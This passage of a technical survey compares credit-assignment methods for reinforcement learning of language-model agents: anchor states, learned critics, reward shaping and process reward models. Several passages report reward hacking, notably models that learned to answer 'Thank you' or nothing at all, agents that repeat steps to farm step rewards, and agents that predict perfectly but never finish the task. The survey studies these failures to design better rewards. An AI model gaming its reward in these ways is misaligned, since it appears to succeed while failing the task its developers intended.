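This is the share of the variation in returns that the choice of action explains. Multiplying the unnormalised anchor credit by this share also minimises its mean squared error against the true advantage. In the "three meat" case, AdaStep reduces the two credits to +1.07 and +0.35, which implies a weight of about 0.15.

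In the data-access example, the choice of action at step 2 accounts for 0.04 of the total variance of 0.21, so the correct weight is 0.19. After the request, the query alone determines the outcome, so the weight is 1. AdaStep therefore shifts emphasis from step 2 to step 3, where the anchor credit is accurate. But multiplying by 0.19 only shrinks the request's anchor credit in rollout C from +0.25 to about +0.05. The credit still has the wrong sign, and the equally noisy trajectory term keeps its full weight.

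Estimating the weight requires at least two different actions and at least two returns for each. For groups that don't meet these conditions but have varying returns, Wang and colleagues tested three default weights with Qwen2.5-7B. On WebShop, success was 82.4% with a default of 1, 80.1% with 0 and 77.0% with the average of the estimated weights. The choice of default therefore changed success by up to 5.4 points, slightly more than AdaStep's 4.8-point gain over GiGPO in the same environment.

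AdaStep nevertheless averaged 0.5 to 9.4 points higher than GiGPO for all three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text environment with science tasks. With the 7B model, it also beat every fixed weight tested on ALFWorld and WebShop, which suggests that adapting the weight to the state helps.

### When states never recur

Anchor methods behave differently when rollouts share only their starting state. In GiGPO, the anchor term is then zero after the first step, so later steps get only the trajectory term, as in ordinary GRPO.

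Zhu and colleagues expect GAGPO to approach a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one based on each rollout's full return. Their formulas imply something worse. If a state occurs once, its estimated value is simply the return that followed it. When the next state also occurs once, the temporal-difference residual is

rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ − Rₜ = 0

because Rₜ is defined as rₜ + γRₜ₊₁. Every step after the first gets zero credit, and the first step gets credit for the whole outcome. GRAFT's formulas have the same property. More generally, once a rollout enters states that no other rollout visits, these methods assign the rest of its outcome to the step that took it there. A software agent that opens an unusual file at step 3 and makes a fatal mistake at step 30 would learn to avoid opening the file, and nothing about the mistake. Uniform credit would be noisier, but the later steps would at least learn the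 right thing on average.

One remedy is to match states approximately. GRAFT can convert states to numerical vectors with a text-embedding model and merge those that are sufficiently similar, so states with the same meaning can match even if their wording differs. However, this can also merge states that look alike but have very different values. In the data-access example, "access granted" and "access refused" differ by one word, but the outcome could depend on that word. A useful similarity measure therefore has to reflect how likely the agent is to succeed from each state, which is close to what a critic learns to predict.

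## Does a learned critic assign credit more precisely than these baselines?

A critic can estimate the value of a state that occurs only once, because it learns patterns that many states share. A software agent may never open the same combination of files twice, but a critic trained on thousands of its rollouts can learn that a newly failing test usually lowers the chance of success.

A critic also needs only one rollout per task. A batch of 256 rollouts can then cover 256 tasks instead of 16 tasks with 16 rollouts each, and training doesn't have to wait for the slowest rollout in each group.

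An accurate critic can also keep luck in later steps from affecting a step's credit. The credit still includes luck in the environment's immediate reply, such as the reviewer's random refusal in the earlier example. Separating that luck from the agent's decision requires predicting the action value Q as well as the state value V. *SAPO* (2026) uses a single model to represent the policy, V and Q.

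All of this assumes accurate predictions. The critics in this section predict task success, and a later section covers those that predict safety costs.

### Why many developers dropped the critic

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after GRPO's success in DeepSeek-R1. One reason was memory. Removing a separate critic cuts memory use by about half, according to *RC-GRPO* (2026). A smaller critic would also save memory, but *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) found that a single small critic did worse than a full-size one. It therefore combines two small critics, and its smaller design reduced peak memory by 20%.

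Another reason was that critics often started with inaccurate estimates. Developers commonly initialised them from a reward model, which learns to score finished responses. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that such a model gives lower scores to less complete responses. When they used it as a critic for mathematical reasoning, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

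For example, suppose a response has a 50% chance of being right whether the model stops now or continues. The critic rates the unfinished response at 0.2 and a longer unfinished one at 0.25. With λ = 0, stopping gets an average credit of 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, while continuing gets only 0.25 − 0.2 = +0.05. Training therefore favours stopping early, even though this doesn't change the chance of being right.

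Long sequences make such errors hard to correct. In token-level GAE, the weight on a reward n tokens away is λⁿ (with γ = 1), which is only 0.006 after 100 tokens at λ = 0.95. If the critic's training targets use the same λ, the targets for early tokens come almost entirely from the critic's own predictions rather than the actual outcome.

### Pretraining and separate values of λ

Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, makes two changes to PPO. Before reinforcement learning, it trains the critic to predict the actual outcomes of responses sampled from the frozen policy. During reinforcement learning, it uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages, so that the critic keeps learning from actual outcomes while the policy gets less noisy credit.

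On AIME, a US mathematics competition, a 32B model scored 5.6% with ordinary PPO, 35.8% with GRPO and 41.9% with VC-PPO. The VC-PPO result used a λ of 0.99 for the policy. Its score was similar at 0.95 (41.3%) but fell to 29.4%, below GRPO's, at 1. After 100 updates of reinforcement learning, a critic pretrained for 100 steps gave better results than one pretrained for 50 or 150.

*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, adjusts the policy's λ to the response length l:

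λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With its setting of α = 0.05, λ is 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. Credit therefore reaches back over only about 5% of the response, whatever its length. The final reward's direct weight on the first token is about e^(−1/α), or two billionths, so credit for early tokens depends almost entirely on the critic.

VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024. Its score fell to 11 without critic pretraining, to 33 without separate values of λ, and to 45 without the length adjustment. These ablations show that a critic needs careful training, but they are weaker evidence that it beats a group baseline. DAPO, the main comparison without a critic, scored 50, but that figure came from an earlier report. VAPO also used an additional loss on correct answers, which raised its score by about 6 points, and sampled each problem 16 times, which raised it by another 5.

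*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, because all its methods share one policy objective and use the same number of rollouts. The proposed method restricts the critic's predictions to the possible range of rewards. It does not rescale advantages within each batch, because advantages should shrink towards zero as the policy approaches its best performance, and rescaling would turn the remaining noise into large updates. On mathematics, the method with one response per problem matched or beat a group baseline with 16. It also learned faster on open-ended questions scored with a rubric, though the group baseline eventually caught up.

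Their experiments also show how a critic can look more accurate than it is. The usual measure is explained variance, the share of variation in the targets that the critic predicts. With λ = 0.99 in the targets, explained variance quickly approached 1 because the targets contained the critic's own predictions, but training remained unstable. Measuring explained variance against actual outcomes avoids this problem. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that even this measure depends on how much each policy's outcomes vary, so a higher number does not prove that the critic is better. The continuations described earlier are a more direct test.

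### Critics that value whole steps

In turn-PPO, Li and colleagues estimate the value of each step instead of each token, which shortens the sequence over which credit must be propagated. They note that ArCHer, a 2024 method, already combined a step-level critic with token-level policy updates.

Li and colleagues found that token-level PPO needed γ and λ to stay at 1, since even a tiny reduction leaves a reward with almost no effect on tokens thousands of positions earlier. Turn-PPO worked well with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9. With these settings, the final reward has a direct weight of 35% at the first step of a ten-step task, but it would have less than 0.1% in a 64-step task, so they probably don't suit much longer tasks.

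The table gives their average rewards, which are not success rates. "Thinking" means that the model writes long reasoning before it acts.

| Environment | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no thinking | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
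| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

PPO's main benefit here was stability. Where GRPO finished training, turn-PPO led it by only 0.02 to 0.03, and token-level PPO about matched it. On WebShop, GRPO used 16 rollouts per task and PPO used one, so each PPO batch covered 16 times as many tasks. That difference can't explain the crashes on Sokoban, where both methods used groups of 16. In the WebShop thinking runs, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation or its penalty for diverging from the reference model didn't prevent the crashes, and using more varied tasks only delayed them.

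Turn-PPO's lead over token-level PPO may not come entirely from better credit assignment. Turn-PPO also clips whole responses, which blocked far more updates on Sokoban and could have stabilised training by itself. Li and colleagues don't report how many training runs each figure covers.

They also found that the critic's learning rate had to be about 5 to 10 times the policy's, and that small changes to either rate could make training fail. Other methods also use a higher rate for the critic, with a ratio of 2 in Yuan and colleagues' method and 10 in Qi and colleagues'. The critic has to keep up with a policy that changes after every update, so anyone who tests PPO with equal learning rates may be testing a critic that lags behind.

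### Giving the critic information that the agent lacks

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that is unavailable to the agent. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives the critic a reference solution, or the other rollouts of the same task with their rewards. In the data-access example, a critic given the name of the table containing the answer could lower its prediction as soon as the agent queried a different one, without solving the task itself.

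At λ = 1, the policy gradient remains unbiased if the critic's extra information is independent of the action being judged, given the history so far. A fixed answer key meets this condition, but later feedback on the same rollout does not, because the action may have influenced it. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that critics can use any state-dependent privileged signal without biasing the gradient.

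Venkatraman and colleagues tested whether extra information helps a critic, using 4B models on tasks including a version of Sudoku in which the agent fills in one cell per step. On Sudoku, an ordinary critic did worse than the group average, but a critic that could see the solved grid did better than both. On a task about predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the critic did slightly worse than the group average without seeing the other three responses in the group, and better when it could read them. The comparison uses rewards during training, not on held-out tasks, and each critic had only 20 steps of pretraining.

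A safer option is to mix the two baselines. Venkatraman and colleagues' TETHER uses

b = (1 − ρ) × (average reward of the other rollouts) + ρ × V(s)

TETHER starts with ρ = 0 and after each batch sets ρ to the value that would have best predicted the rewards. It beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks but trailed the group average on Sudoku. Surprisingly, ρ also rose highest on Sudoku, so the critic eventually predicted returns quite well there. Its poor early predictions probably slowed the policy's learning too much for later accuracy to make up, which is another argument for pretraining.

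Better predictions from the critic do not guarantee a better agent. When Qi and colleagues gave the critic the answers to a small set of 1,460 problems, training sped up, but accuracy on other problems peaked earlier and then declined. On the rubric task, showing the critic the rubric raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy.

### PPO against GRPO on agent tasks

In Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments, PPO with a critic reached 54.4% with a 1.5B model, far below GRPO's 72.8%. With a 7B model, PPO was slightly ahead, at 80.4% compared with 77.6%. This may be because a larger model makes a better critic. Tuning may also explain the difference, since a poorly tuned critic can hurt performance more than a poorly tuned group average.

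ByteDance chose PPO for UI-TARS-2, an agent that operates computers and phones and plays games from screenshots. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) says that PPO "consistently outperforms GRPO by a clear margin" in a preliminary evaluation. The evidence is training reward curves on two kinds of web task, and the report doesn't say how much tuning each method received. The final recipe includes critic pretraining, separate values of λ and VAPO's length adjustment. ByteDance added the pretraining after finding that the critic's predictions were often negatively correlated with the rewards. Subtracting such predictions makes the credit noisier than subtracting a constant would.

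Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 also learned agent tasks with a critic, using SAO, the method from *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). SAO uses one rollout per task, updates the critic twice per batch and freezes the critic's attention layers. According to the paper's abstract, SAO consistently beat GRPO and its variants on benchmarks that include SWE-bench Verified. SAO also changes the clipping, so this result alone doesn't isolate the critic's effect. An ablation isolates it better by keeping the single rollouts but replacing the critic with the average of each task's eight most recent rewards, which gave much worse results. *Li²SAO* (2026), which presents a follow-up method, notes that SAO depends on large-scale pretraining of its critic.

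The comparison by Wei and colleagues is more informative because it varies the batch size. They trained a 4B model on command-line tasks of up to 64 steps, where hidden tests determined the reward. With 128 or 512 rollouts per update, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points on two test sets. With 2,048 rollouts, all methods scored within 0.6 points of each other.

PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with 342 for GRPO. Including the 16,000 rollouts used to pretrain the critic, PPO needed about 42,000 rollouts, while GRPO needed about 102,000. At the largest batch size, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

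### Less noise, more bias

Wei and colleagues explain the effect of batch size by comparing estimated gradients with the true one. Let c be the cosine similarity between a method's average gradient and the true gradient, and let ν measure the noise of a single rollout relative to the size of the average gradient. For a batch of B rollouts, the expected similarity to the true gradient is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

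Larger batches reduce the effect of noise but can't raise the similarity above c. A critic tends to lower ν, which matters most when B is small. When λ is below 1, the critic's errors also lower c, which matters more as B grows.

They measured both quantities on simulated control tasks, where two million rollouts closely approximated the true gradient. On HalfCheetah, which simulates a running robot, the group baseline's ν rose from 144 with 5 actions per rollout to 4,032 with 200. With 200 actions, a batch of 1,024 therefore reaches only 45% of the highest similarity the method can achieve, while a batch of 65,536 reaches 97%. Every version of PPO had a lower c than the group baseline, and PPO had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons.

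This is the most direct evidence on precision, and it shows that the critic's credit was usually less noisy but less accurate on average. The policies were small networks, so these effects may be quite different in size for language models.

Relying heavily on the critic's later predictions was seldom worthwhile with large batches. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored almost the same as PPO with λ slightly below 1. Language models seem more sensitive to λ. Venkatraman and colleagues got clearly higher rewards with λ = 0.999888 than with λ = 1 on responses of up to 8,192 tokens. They point out that several earlier studies, including Ahmadian and colleagues', compared λ = 1 only with much lower values. Those studies could have rejected critics because they didn't test a narrow range of good values.

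### What makes these comparisons hard to interpret

Besides pretraining their critic, Wei and colleagues gave it each task's grading tests and the target state of the system, neither of which GRPO used. Their results may therefore overstate what an ordinary critic can do. The command-line experiment had only one training run per setting, so its error bars reflect variation across repeated evaluations but not across training runs.

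Other designs may favour GRPO. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives PPO 16 rollouts per task to match the sampling budget of GRPO and GiGPO, and trains the critic without a warm-up. However, Li and colleagues found that PPO works best with one rollout per task across many tasks. A fair test would fix the total number of rollouts and divide them among tasks in the way that works best for each method.

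### When each choice has support

A learned critic is most worth using when rollouts are long and take a lot of compute, so that each update uses at most a few hundred of them. Most of the good results came from critics that were pretrained, had a higher learning rate than the policy, and used λ very close to 1. A critic is even more worth using when it can be given information hidden from the agent, such as grading tests.

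The evidence favors a group average over a learned critic when rollouts take little enough compute to run in large batches, tasks are short, or memory is tight. The 1.5B result on ALFWorld suggests that a group average is also safer for teams that can't do much tuning. TETHER is a middle option for teams that already sample groups.

Anchor states are the best-supported option where exact states recur often. On ALFWorld, GiGPO beat Feng and colleagues' PPO by 32 points with the 1.5B model and 10 points with the 7B model, although a better-trained critic might narrow that gap.

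## What must a step reward satisfy to speed learning without changing the goal?

The methods described so far divide an outcome reward among the steps. A designer can also add rewards for individual steps, so that the agent gets feedback before the task ends. But the agent may then learn to collect these step rewards instead of doing the task.

Klassen (2016) gives a small example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same name. A cyclist moves along a line of positions towards a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so every round trip gives a net reward of 1. With no time limit, the cyclist can collect more reward by riding back and forth forever than by reaching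 the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which this happened. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of step reward that rules out such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds to each step's reward

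F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line add 3 for each move forward and subtract 3 for each move back. A round trip now loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

The proof is short. Over a trajectory from s₀ to s_T, the added rewards sum to

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is zero in every final state, only −Φ(s₀) remains. It is the same for all trajectories from that start, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: for any other form of added reward, there are environments in which it makes a suboptimal policy look best.

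The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Suppose a designer gives the data-access agent a potential of 0.1 once it has access, and doesn't reset it at the final state. An agent that gets access and then fails keeps the 0.1, and this partial credit for failure can change which policy is best.

The guarantee holds for any potential, however poor, but how much learning speeds up depends on which potential is used. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. In a grid world where moves succeed 80% of the time, a rough substitute is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

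Because of the same cancellation, the rewards added from step t onward sum to −Φ(sₜ), so shaping subtracts Φ(sₜ) from the return, as a baseline would. If an algorithm credits each step with its full return, a good baseline would therefore speed learning at least as much as shaping. Shaping can help more when the algorithm gives more weight to nearby rewards, as generalized advantage estimation does with λ below 1. For algorithms that store estimates of Q, Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping leads to the same updates as using the potential to set the initial estimates.

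### What group normalisation does to the guarantee

The potentials cancel only if the algorithm adds up the raw rewards. The step-reward version of GRPO described earlier normalises each reward before summing, which breaks the cancellation. Suppose two rollouts fail, one after two steps and the other after five, and the starting state has a potential of 0.7. With γ = 1, shaping adds −0.7 to each rollout's total, an average of −0.2 over the seven steps. Subtracting this average from every step's reward changes the totals to −0.3 for the short rollout and +0.3 for the long one, so training favours longer failures.

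When the average is positive, the preference reverses. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observed this on mathematics problems, where a model trained with such a baseline eventually wrote its whole answer as a single, very long step. An algorithm can avoid this by summing the rewards first and then subtracting one baseline from each return.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents to predict features of the next observation, such as their location. Each step earned a reward of λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), where Φₜ is the accuracy of the prediction at step t and λ is 0.1. These rewards sum to at most 0.1 over a rollout, while success on ALFWorld earns a reward of 10. But when every rollout in a group fails, only the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions still differ between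 rollouts, and the division magnifies these differences, as described earlier. If most of the variation comes from the prediction reward, λ cancels out, so making λ smaller doesn't help.

All eleven runs that kept this reward and the usual division collapsed. On ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting perfectly but used all 50 steps and never succeeded. The table gives success rates late in training for a 4B model on ALFWorld.

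| Prediction reward | Normalisation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | mean and standard deviation | 49.5% |
| Yes | mean and standard deviation | 1.0% |
| Yes | same, without groups that all failed | 39.6% |
| Yes | mean only | 51.6% |
| No | mean only | 52.6% |

Reducing λ to 0.03 or 0.01 did not prevent the collapse. Most of these settings had only one training run, but the gap between 1.0% and 51.6% is too large to be noise.

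The prediction reward resembles potential-based shaping, but Wang points out that Φ depends on the agent's own predictions as well as the state, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The experiment shows that a small coefficient offers no protection if the algorithm rescales the reward afterwards, but it doesn't show that normalisation breaks a valid potential. Even without the rescaling, the prediction reward brought no improvement.

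### Correctness, value and progress

A step score can measure whether the step is correct, how promising the resulting state is (its value), or how much the step changed the chance of success (its progress). These three quantities differ considerably in the data-access example.

| Step | Correct? | Value afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the sources | yes | 0.7 | 0 |
| Request access | yes | 0.5 | −0.2 |
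| Use the password | works, but unsafe | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| Right query after a request | yes | 1 | +0.5 |
| Right query after the password | yes | 1 | +0.1 |
| Wrong query after a request | no | 0 | −0.5 |

Listing the sources again is also correct, so an agent rewarded for each correct step can keep listing them. Rewarding value has the same flaw, because each repeat earns 0.7 although it changes nothing. Ten repeats earn 7, much more than finishing the task. Rewarding progress instead would give each repeat zero.

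In a deterministic environment with only an outcome reward, progress equals potential-based shaping with the value as the potential, except that the final state keeps its value of 1 or 0. A rollout's total progress is therefore its outcome minus the starting value, so the policy that maximises total progress also maximises success. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove more generally, in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the step reward without changing which policy is best. They also construct an environment in which rewarding Q-values instead leads to a policy that falls short of the best one by at least a third of the reward range.

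Progress can also guide search better than value does. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two partial solutions to a mathematics problem. Ranking the next steps by value keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05, because it started from a promising state, and discards one that raises the chance by 0.20 from a worse state.

Progress measures only how much a step helps with the task. Discouraging use of the password requires a safety penalty, which changes the goal on purpose. A later section covers such penalties.

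### Why measure progress under a different policy?

Setlur and colleagues add progress to the usual credit for the outcome:

credit = Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

Here π is the policy being trained, α is a weight, and μ is another policy, called the *prover*. The prover's progress, A^μ, is how much the step changes the prover's chance of solving the problem.

If the prover is the policy being trained, the progress term adds nothing new. After subtracting a baseline, the credit is (1 + α)A^π, which points in the same direction as the outcome reward alone. A policy that fails from almost every state also has almost no progress to measure. A very strong prover can't separate useful steps from useless ones, because it succeeds after either. When Setlur and colleagues used the Q-values of strong provers as rewards, the trained models just rephrased the question.

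The prover should therefore be good enough to succeed sometimes, but not so good that every step looks equally promising. One way to build such a prover is to sample K solutions from the original policy and keep the best. If the original policy succeeds with probability Q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. Suppose the original policy has a 5% chance of success after one step and a 10% chance after another. The gap between the two steps grows from 5 to 16 percentage points with K = 4, but shrinks to 0.6 points with K = 100.

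In Setlur and colleagues' theorem, the guaranteed improvement grows with how much the prover's progress varies between actions, and shrinks when the prover and the policy disagree about which actions are good. A weaker model can have both high variation and low disagreement. In their experiments on math problems, the 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both the 2B and the 9B model.

Reinforcement learning with progress rewards raised accuracy by 11 points for the 2B model and 15 points for the 9B model, over 7 points more than outcome rewards did. It also matched the accuracy of outcome rewards in about a sixth of the training iterations, not counting the rollouts needed to train the progress model. Setlur and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration, because a useful step can get positive credit even in a failed solution.

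However, this credit formula loses the shaping guarantee because it counts the prover's progress only at the step itself. If it also counted the prover's progress at later steps, the prover's values would cancel, leaving only a baseline and (1 + α) times the outcome, and the prover could not influence learning.

This influence can also favour the worse approach. Suppose approach X works 60% of the time for the agent and 40% for the prover, while approach Y works 50% of the time for the agent and 80% for the prover. The outcome reward alone favours X, but with α = 1, the totals are 1.0 for X and 1.3 for Y (before subtracting the prover's starting value, which is the same for both), so training favours Y. This helps if the agent can learn to carry out Y as well as the prover does, but hurts if it can't.

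### How process reward models learn their scores

The training labels of a process reward model determine which of the three quantities it predicts.

In the earlier approach, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people judge whether each reasoning step in solutions to mathematics problems was correct, then trained a model to predict those judgments. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), supervising each step improved performance by about 8% compared with supervising only the final answer. That gain came from choosing among finished solutions, not from reinforcement learning.

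Cheng and colleagues later used the human labels from that project to train their own process reward model. They replaced the last layer of a 7B mathematics model with one that outputs a single score, trained that layer alone, and then trained the whole model to classify steps as correct or incorrect.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced human checkers with a model that completes the solution several times from each step. The step's label depends on how many completions reach the right answer. This score measures the step's value, which is the model's chance of reaching the right answer from there, rather than its correctness. A wrong step can therefore score well if the model often recovers from it. Subtracting the value before a step from the value after it gives the step's progress.

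Setlur and colleagues found that when collecting these labels with few rollouts, it was better to cover many different solutions. With more rollouts, it was better to run more continuations from each step to reduce noise in the labels.

A model can also learn to estimate progress without using continuations. Zhang describes RUDDER, a 2019 method that predicts the final return from each partial trajectory and credits each step with the change in that prediction.

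Automatic labels cost much less than human ones, but Setlur and colleagues report that earlier models trained on them improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. These models also make errors, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards steps they score too highly.

### Summed scores and the minimum

Cheng and colleagues argue that the main cause of this exploitation is the usual practice of adding up step scores. Their method, PURE, uses the worst score instead. If step w has the lowest score in an answer, the return from step t is

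Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and 0 for t > w

The table compares the two rules on an invented answer with one error.

| Step | Score | Summed return | Minimum return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the approach | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| Explain the plan | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Calculate wrongly | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| State the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With summed scores, the plan gets a large positive return even though the answer is wrong. Stopping after the two planning steps would earn 1.6, more than the complete attempt. The minimum rule gives every step up to the error the same negative return and gives later steps a return of zero. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores, so existing code can still add up the results.

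Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When the scores were summed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. It had learned to write out its thinking without solving the problem. The next table gives average accuracy with the minimum rule. "Both" means that outcome rewards were added on only a tenth of the problems.

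| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | Step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

On one benchmark, training with step scores reached the same accuracy as training with outcome rewards in about 30% as many updates. But the minimum rule delayed exploitation of the reward without preventing it. After about 270 updates with step scores alone, the measured score kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with phrases such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. The reward model processes text from left to right, so its high scores for these openings didn't depend on whether a solution followed.

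The accuracy figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect such late collapses. The largest gain from combining both rewards was 5.0 points over outcome rewards alone, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a test with only 40 questions. The combination still beat outcome rewards alone for all three models, so some benefit seems likely.

It is less clear that summation itself caused the early collapse. Sums are also larger than minimums, so the updates may have been too big. Averaging the scores would help separate these explanations.

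The minimum rule also changes the goal from solving the task to avoiding a bad step. That goal suits a mathematical proof, where one error can invalidate the result, better than it suits an agent, which can often undo a mistake. A shopping agent that opens the wrong product, goes back and buys the right one has succeeded, but its return would still depend on the wrong click. If that click had the lowest score, the steps that corrected it would earn a return of zero.

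### Are step rewards necessary in theory?

If outcome rewards already contain enough information, step rewards may not be worth the trouble. Jia and colleagues show that learning from total rewards is, under certain conditions, not much harder than learning from a reward for every step. They consider a fixed dataset of trajectories that records only the total reward R of each. A learner can look for the step rewards r that best explain these totals:

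minimise Σ (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²

where the outer sum runs over the trajectories and H is the number of steps. The learner then trains a policy on the estimated step rewards. With n trajectories, the error in evaluating a policy is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C/n)

apart from a term for the number of candidate reward functions. C measures *coverage*. It is the largest ratio between how often the evaluated policy takes an action in some state and how often the policy that collected the data did.

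Surprisingly, C compares single steps instead of whole trajectories. If a new policy chooses some action twice as often at each of 20 steps, the ratio can be 2 for every step but about a million for the whole trajectory. Comparing single steps is enough because many trajectories pass through the same state. Even if errors in the estimated rewards cancel within one trajectory, they can't cancel in every combination of beginnings and endings that meet in a shared state.

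This argument is much weaker when states don't recur. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that if the state contains all the text so far, covering single steps becomes essentially equivalent to covering whole trajectories. This applies to language model agents whose state is the full interaction history, for the same reason that anchor states are rare in open-ended tasks. The theorem also requires the true reward function to be among the candidates. Even when these conditions hold, the data the bound requires grows with H³, which is about 260,000 for a 64-step task. Real tasks may need far less data, but "not much harder" in theory still allows a very large difference in practice.

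The theorem also covers only step rewards that add up to the total reward and contain no other information. If a task gives a reward only at the end, the correct step rewards are zero at every step but the last, so recovering them doesn't show which earlier step mattered. Human labels and continuations do provide additional information, so the theorem doesn't imply that they are useless.

The result also covers only data already collected. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to agents that explore for themselves. With good coverage, their algorithm needs only about H times as many attempts as a comparable one with step rewards. But they also construct a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters if the agent sees only the outcome, and roughly with the square of the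 number of parameters if it sees both step rewards.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step feedback probably comes from the limitations of current algorithms. That seems plausible, but developers have to work with those algorithms. Chen and colleagues' general method has to search jointly over value and reward functions, a computation they call inefficient. GRPO does no such search, so step rewards may still greatly reduce the data it needs.

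## Where do step rewards for agents come from, and how much do they help?

An agent's environment returns output after every step, and this output often shows whether the step achieved anything. A program can check whether a search ran, whether its results contain the answer, or whether a product page shows the requested colour. Other step rewards use a reference answer or a second model. For each kind, designers need to know how an agent could earn the reward without doing the task.

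### Events that a program or a judge can check

In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of giving rewards: rewarding only the outcome, adding the outcome and step rewards into one sum given at the end, and giving each step's reward at that step.

They call their GRPO algorithm for separate step rewards MT-GRPO. It differs from the multi-turn GRPO in *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, which gives every step of a rollout the same advantage. At each step before the last, MT-GRPO samples G responses from the same state and normalises their step rewards within that group, which gives a step advantage Aˢ. It normalises the outcome rewards separately to get Aᴼ. In a task with K steps, the credit for step k is

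Aₖ = Aˢₖ + αAˢₖ₊₁ + … + α^(K−1−k) Aˢ_(K−1) + α^(K−k) Aᴼ

where α, between 0 and 1, discounts later terms. The last step, which gives the answer, gets only Aᴼ.

For a task with K steps and groups of size G, sampling a group at every state takes G^(K−1) rollouts, or 4,096 for five steps and groups of eight. All rollouts in a group must also have the same number of steps. Wei and colleagues therefore tested MT-GRPO on a two-step task, in which a 7B model searched Wikipedia once and then answered a trivia question. With only two steps, MT-GRPO needs no more rollouts than GRPO.

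The agent trained with MT-GRPO answered 50.1% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% for the agent trained on the sum of the rewards. The agent trained on outcome rewards alone stopped using the tool and scored zero. The first two agents earned almost the same reward for their search results (0.39 and 0.37 out of 0.5), so most of the 17-point gain seems to come from better answers rather than better searches. A likely reason is that the sum also credits the answer for the search before it, which adds noise, as in the leak between tool calls and summaries described earlier.

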